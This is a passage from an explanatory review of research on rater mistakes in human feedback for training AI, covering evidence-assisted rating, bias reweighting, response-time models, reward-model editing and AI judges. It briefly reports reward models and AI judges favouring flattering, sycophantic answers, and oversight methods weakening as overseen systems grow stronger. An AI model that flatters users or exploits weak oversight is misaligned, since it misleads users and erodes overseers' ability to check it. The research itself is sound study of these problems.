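Assuming that unmentioned features don't matter to a rater could do harm when the rater has overlooked something. Suppose a rater prefers a fluent, wrong answer to a clumsy, correct one and mentions only fluency. The learner adds a pair in which a fluent, correct answer beats a clumsy, wrong one. The winning answer is wrong in one pair and correct in the other, so the learner concludes that accuracy doesn't matter to this rater, who may not have checked it.

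A direct question such as "Which answer is more accurate?" avoids this problem. If raters answer it correctly, developers can apply the intended weights themselves, regardless of how much attention accuracy received in the overall choice. A rubric works the same way. But both require a complete list of features and accurate ratings on each, and the raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiments let a bad overall impression affect their ratings of accuracy.

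Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this.

The most obvious remedy is to give feedback givers more time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable, but it also warns that people can misjudge difficult examples even with perfect information and extended time. Xing lists evaluation time among the factors researchers still need to vary in experiments.

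### Showing raters evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports the most informative trial with human raters. It used 1,918 sentences from responses by the company's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Online workers who could search the web agreed with these labels 75.1 percent of the time, and an AI fact-checker agreed 87.7 percent of the time.

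The researchers then compared nine forms of AI help with no help, each with a different group of about 72 participants on average. They focused on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, and it was right about only 60.5 percent of these.

Unassisted workers were right 69.3 percent of the time on these sentences. Workers who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusions, were right 73.3 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. Accuracy on sentences it had misjudged was 64.0 percent with help and 61.5 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

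When the fact-checker was right, adding its reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to 86 percent. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than they would have done alone, even though the page warned them that the material could be misleading. Overall, this fuller help did not significantly improve accuracy. Showing people two opposing AI arguments neither misled nor helped them. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the text because there was so much of it.

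The gain from evidence suggests that workers made some errors because they hadn't found the relevant facts. If every sentence were equally difficult, a rise from 69.3 to 73.3 percent would let a majority vote reach the same reliability with about a third fewer labels. In Xing's model, evidence raises attention, which makes each label more informative.

Workers who saw the evidence were still wrong about more than a quarter of the sentences. The result's p-value of 0.023 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five even if no form of help worked. In a follow-up with 264 people, majority votes based on the evidence were right 84.5 percent of the time on these sentences, compared with 71.3 percent for unassisted majorities in the first experiment. But the follow-up was open to people who had already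 practised in the earlier experiments.

Practice seems to matter a lot. In a later round, unassisted workers judged 82.7 percent of the full set correctly, up from 75.1 percent, although some of the gain may have come from less accurate workers dropping out. In that round, evidence made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, made workers less accurate.

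Jain and colleagues measured the quality of the labels but didn't fit a reward model to them. Peng and colleagues fit one, but their participants already knew the right criterion. So neither study shows that pointing out a neglected feature to real raters changes a learned reward.

### Giving less weight to doubtful comparisons

When the labels already exist, developers can try to work out which ones to trust. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a choice. They turn this into a separate value of β, the reliability parameter in the noisy-rational model, for each comparison:

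$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

Here θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k determines how abruptly it falls. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with a 20 percent probability of bias gets a β of almost 1, and one with a 60 percent probability gets about 0.002. The reward model treats the second label as almost random, so it learns almost nothing from it.

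Suppose three out of four labels favour a biased answer over a correct one. An ordinary reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. If the detector gives the biased labels a D of 0.6 and the correct ones a D of 0.2, the reweighted model scores the correct answer about 5.6 points higher.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions designed to provoke known biases. In one famous example, people read about a politically active woman and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers created the labels without human raters, by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases.

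For the larger dataset, the detector was a small language model that picked the more biased of two answers, which it was given in both orders. The researchers used 20 annotated examples per type of bias to find the types it systematically got wrong, and reversed its scores for those types. They then trained a language model on the resulting reward and tested it on 2,900 new questions. It had answered 42.4 percent correctly before this training.

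| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended on the detector's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that it identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, reweighting raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the detector's scores and found that the resulting weights still did more good than harm on average, but didn't train new models with them.

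On the smaller dataset, reweighting helped when the weights depended on how biased the chosen answer was, but not when they depended only on how likely a question was to provoke bias. The trained model answered 54.6 percent of questions correctly in the first case and 9.4 percent in the second, about the same as without reweighting. The detector therefore has to recognise the biased answer, which in these questions is the wrong one, and an AI system that can do this could simply label the pairs itself.

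Reweighting avoids the limits of comparison data by using information from the detector and some questions with known answers. It also needs some correct labels to weight more heavily, so it can't help when every rater makes the same mistake.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system risks being paternalistic when it discounts what people explicitly chose. They defend their method by arguing that it corrects only biases that psychologists have documented over many years. This defence is weaker for ordinary chatbot answers, where a detector could mistake an unusual taste for a bias.

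Weighting raters instead of individual comparisons looks less promising. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's demographics and psychological traits explained very little of their inconsistency in both PluriHarms and PRISM. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) instead estimates how individual labels affect the reward model and uses expert feedback to analyse what non-experts got wrong. That analysis works only if the experts noticed what the non-experts missed.

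### Using response times

Response times can help separate a close decision from a careless one. Most methods that use them rely on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to favour one option. If v is the rate at which evidence builds up for answer A, and a is the amount the person requires before choosing, then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=2av,\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

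The rate v represents how much better A seems to the person. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that without response times, this model reduces to the standard logit model, of which Bradley-Terry is an example. Choices alone reveal only the product of a and v.

For example, a 60 percent majority for answer A could come from careful raters (a = 0.5) who see a difference of 0.4 or from hasty ones (a = 0.05) who see a difference of 4. According to the second formula, the hasty raters decide a hundred times faster, so decision times distinguish the two cases.

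*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a learner given only binary labels in its prompt can't adapt to every new person's reward, but that it can if it also gets response times. The proof assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that several annotators share the same reward. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a method in which small errors in estimating the times don't bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of how strong a preference is, but acknowledges that the relationship is complicated.

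Xing measured how much information response times contain, using the older experiment in which people chose the bar closer to a target angle. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A response time contained only 0.035 bits about the size of the difference between the bars, but this was far more than the 0.0001 bits in a choice.

The participants also differed by a factor of six in how strongly their choices depended on the real difference. When the bars differed by one step, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61 percent of the time and the most sensitive about 94 percent. For each extra second a participant looked at one bar rather than the other, the log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, nearly as much as for one step of real quality. This could be a default caused by salience, but people may also look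 longer at the option they already favour.

Everything relevant to this task was on the screen. In annotation work, response times can indicate how large a difference seemed to the rater, but they can't be used to detect a difference the rater missed.

### Correcting the data or the reward model

Developers can also train a reward model to ignore a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data (altered copies of existing examples). They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original label, assuming that added jargon would not make the worse answer the better one.

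Further training on such pairs, mixed with ordinary Chatbot Arena examples, reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The effect varied between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The last two results are overcorrections. Before this training, the reward models already favoured lists about as much as people did, and favoured flattery slightly less than people did. The altered answer always loses in the new pairs, so training on them can only reduce a model's preference for a feature. Developers therefore need to know how much people like a feature before deciding to penalise it. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

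Fein and colleagues left the training data alone and edited the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers h. To find the direction that represents length, they averaged these numbers for long correct answers and for short correct ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p, and the edited representation is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

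This removes the part of h that lies along p. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the edited version is (0, 4).

The edit reduced the bias towards long answers in an older reward model and the bias against them in newer ones. A similar edit reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty. After that edit, the reward models scored the direct version of an answer higher when they had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged version higher when they had not. Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on a general test slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

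The method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with signals useful for judging answers inside these reward models.

Both methods require someone to name the feature first, because developers need examples that differ in it. Movva and colleagues' automatic search can suggest candidates, but it is unlikely to find factual errors. Naming the feature lets developers separate it from others that usually occur with it, which they often can't do with ordinary comparisons.

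Removing a shortcut from the fitted reward doesn't add back what the raters left out. The rater from earlier gives correctness a weight of 0.6 instead of 3, and polish its full weight of 1. If developers remove polish from the fitted reward, a correct, plain answer beats a wrong, polished one by 0.6 points. If the rater never checks facts, the fitted weights are 0 for correctness and 1 for polish, so removing polish gives every answer the same score.

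### Replacing human raters with AI

An AI judge can read every word and check sources without getting tired, so it could avoid omissions caused by haste. In terms of the theory, it can give each comparison more attention with less effort. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker did better than the majority vote of unassisted workers, which was right 80.6 percent of the time in the first experiment. Developers still have to specify what an AI judge should assess and assume that it can recognise the relevant features.

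AI judges make mistakes too. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers much more often than people did. Wu tested whether language models, like human raters, fail to notice when their choices are swapped. The models relied on superficial cues, and Wu warns against treating them as a simple replacement for human raters. Horter and colleagues' detector could not reliably identify several of the biases it was meant to find. Some of these failures may arise because language models learn from human writing and feedback, but the experiments don't establish that human omissions caused them.

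The question developers ask an AI judge may also affect what it detects. In Horter and colleagues' larger experiment, one version of the Mistral model answered 42.4 percent of the questions correctly before training. A related version, asked which of two answers was more biased, chose correctly 82.2 percent of the time after the researchers corrected its systematic errors. The comparison is imperfect because of the different versions and the correction, but it suggests that AI judges, like people, may do better when the question names the problem.

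People and AI systems don't always make the same mistakes, so combining their judgments can be more accurate than using either alone. When Jain and colleagues kept the fact-checker's verdicts where it was confident and used unassisted majority votes elsewhere, accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. When they instead used votes from workers who had seen the evidence, it reached 91.3 percent. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so these figures may be slightly too high.

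*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies another arrangement, in which a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers with the help of a debate. It warns that machine-made labels can be brittle or exploitable. It also cites earlier work in which every oversight method tested became less successful as the system being overseen grew stronger.

Jain and colleagues expect people to keep providing data for training AI judges and checking their accuracy. Human raters supplied the answer key in their study, so a fact-checker that caught a false claim the raters had missed would have been marked wrong.
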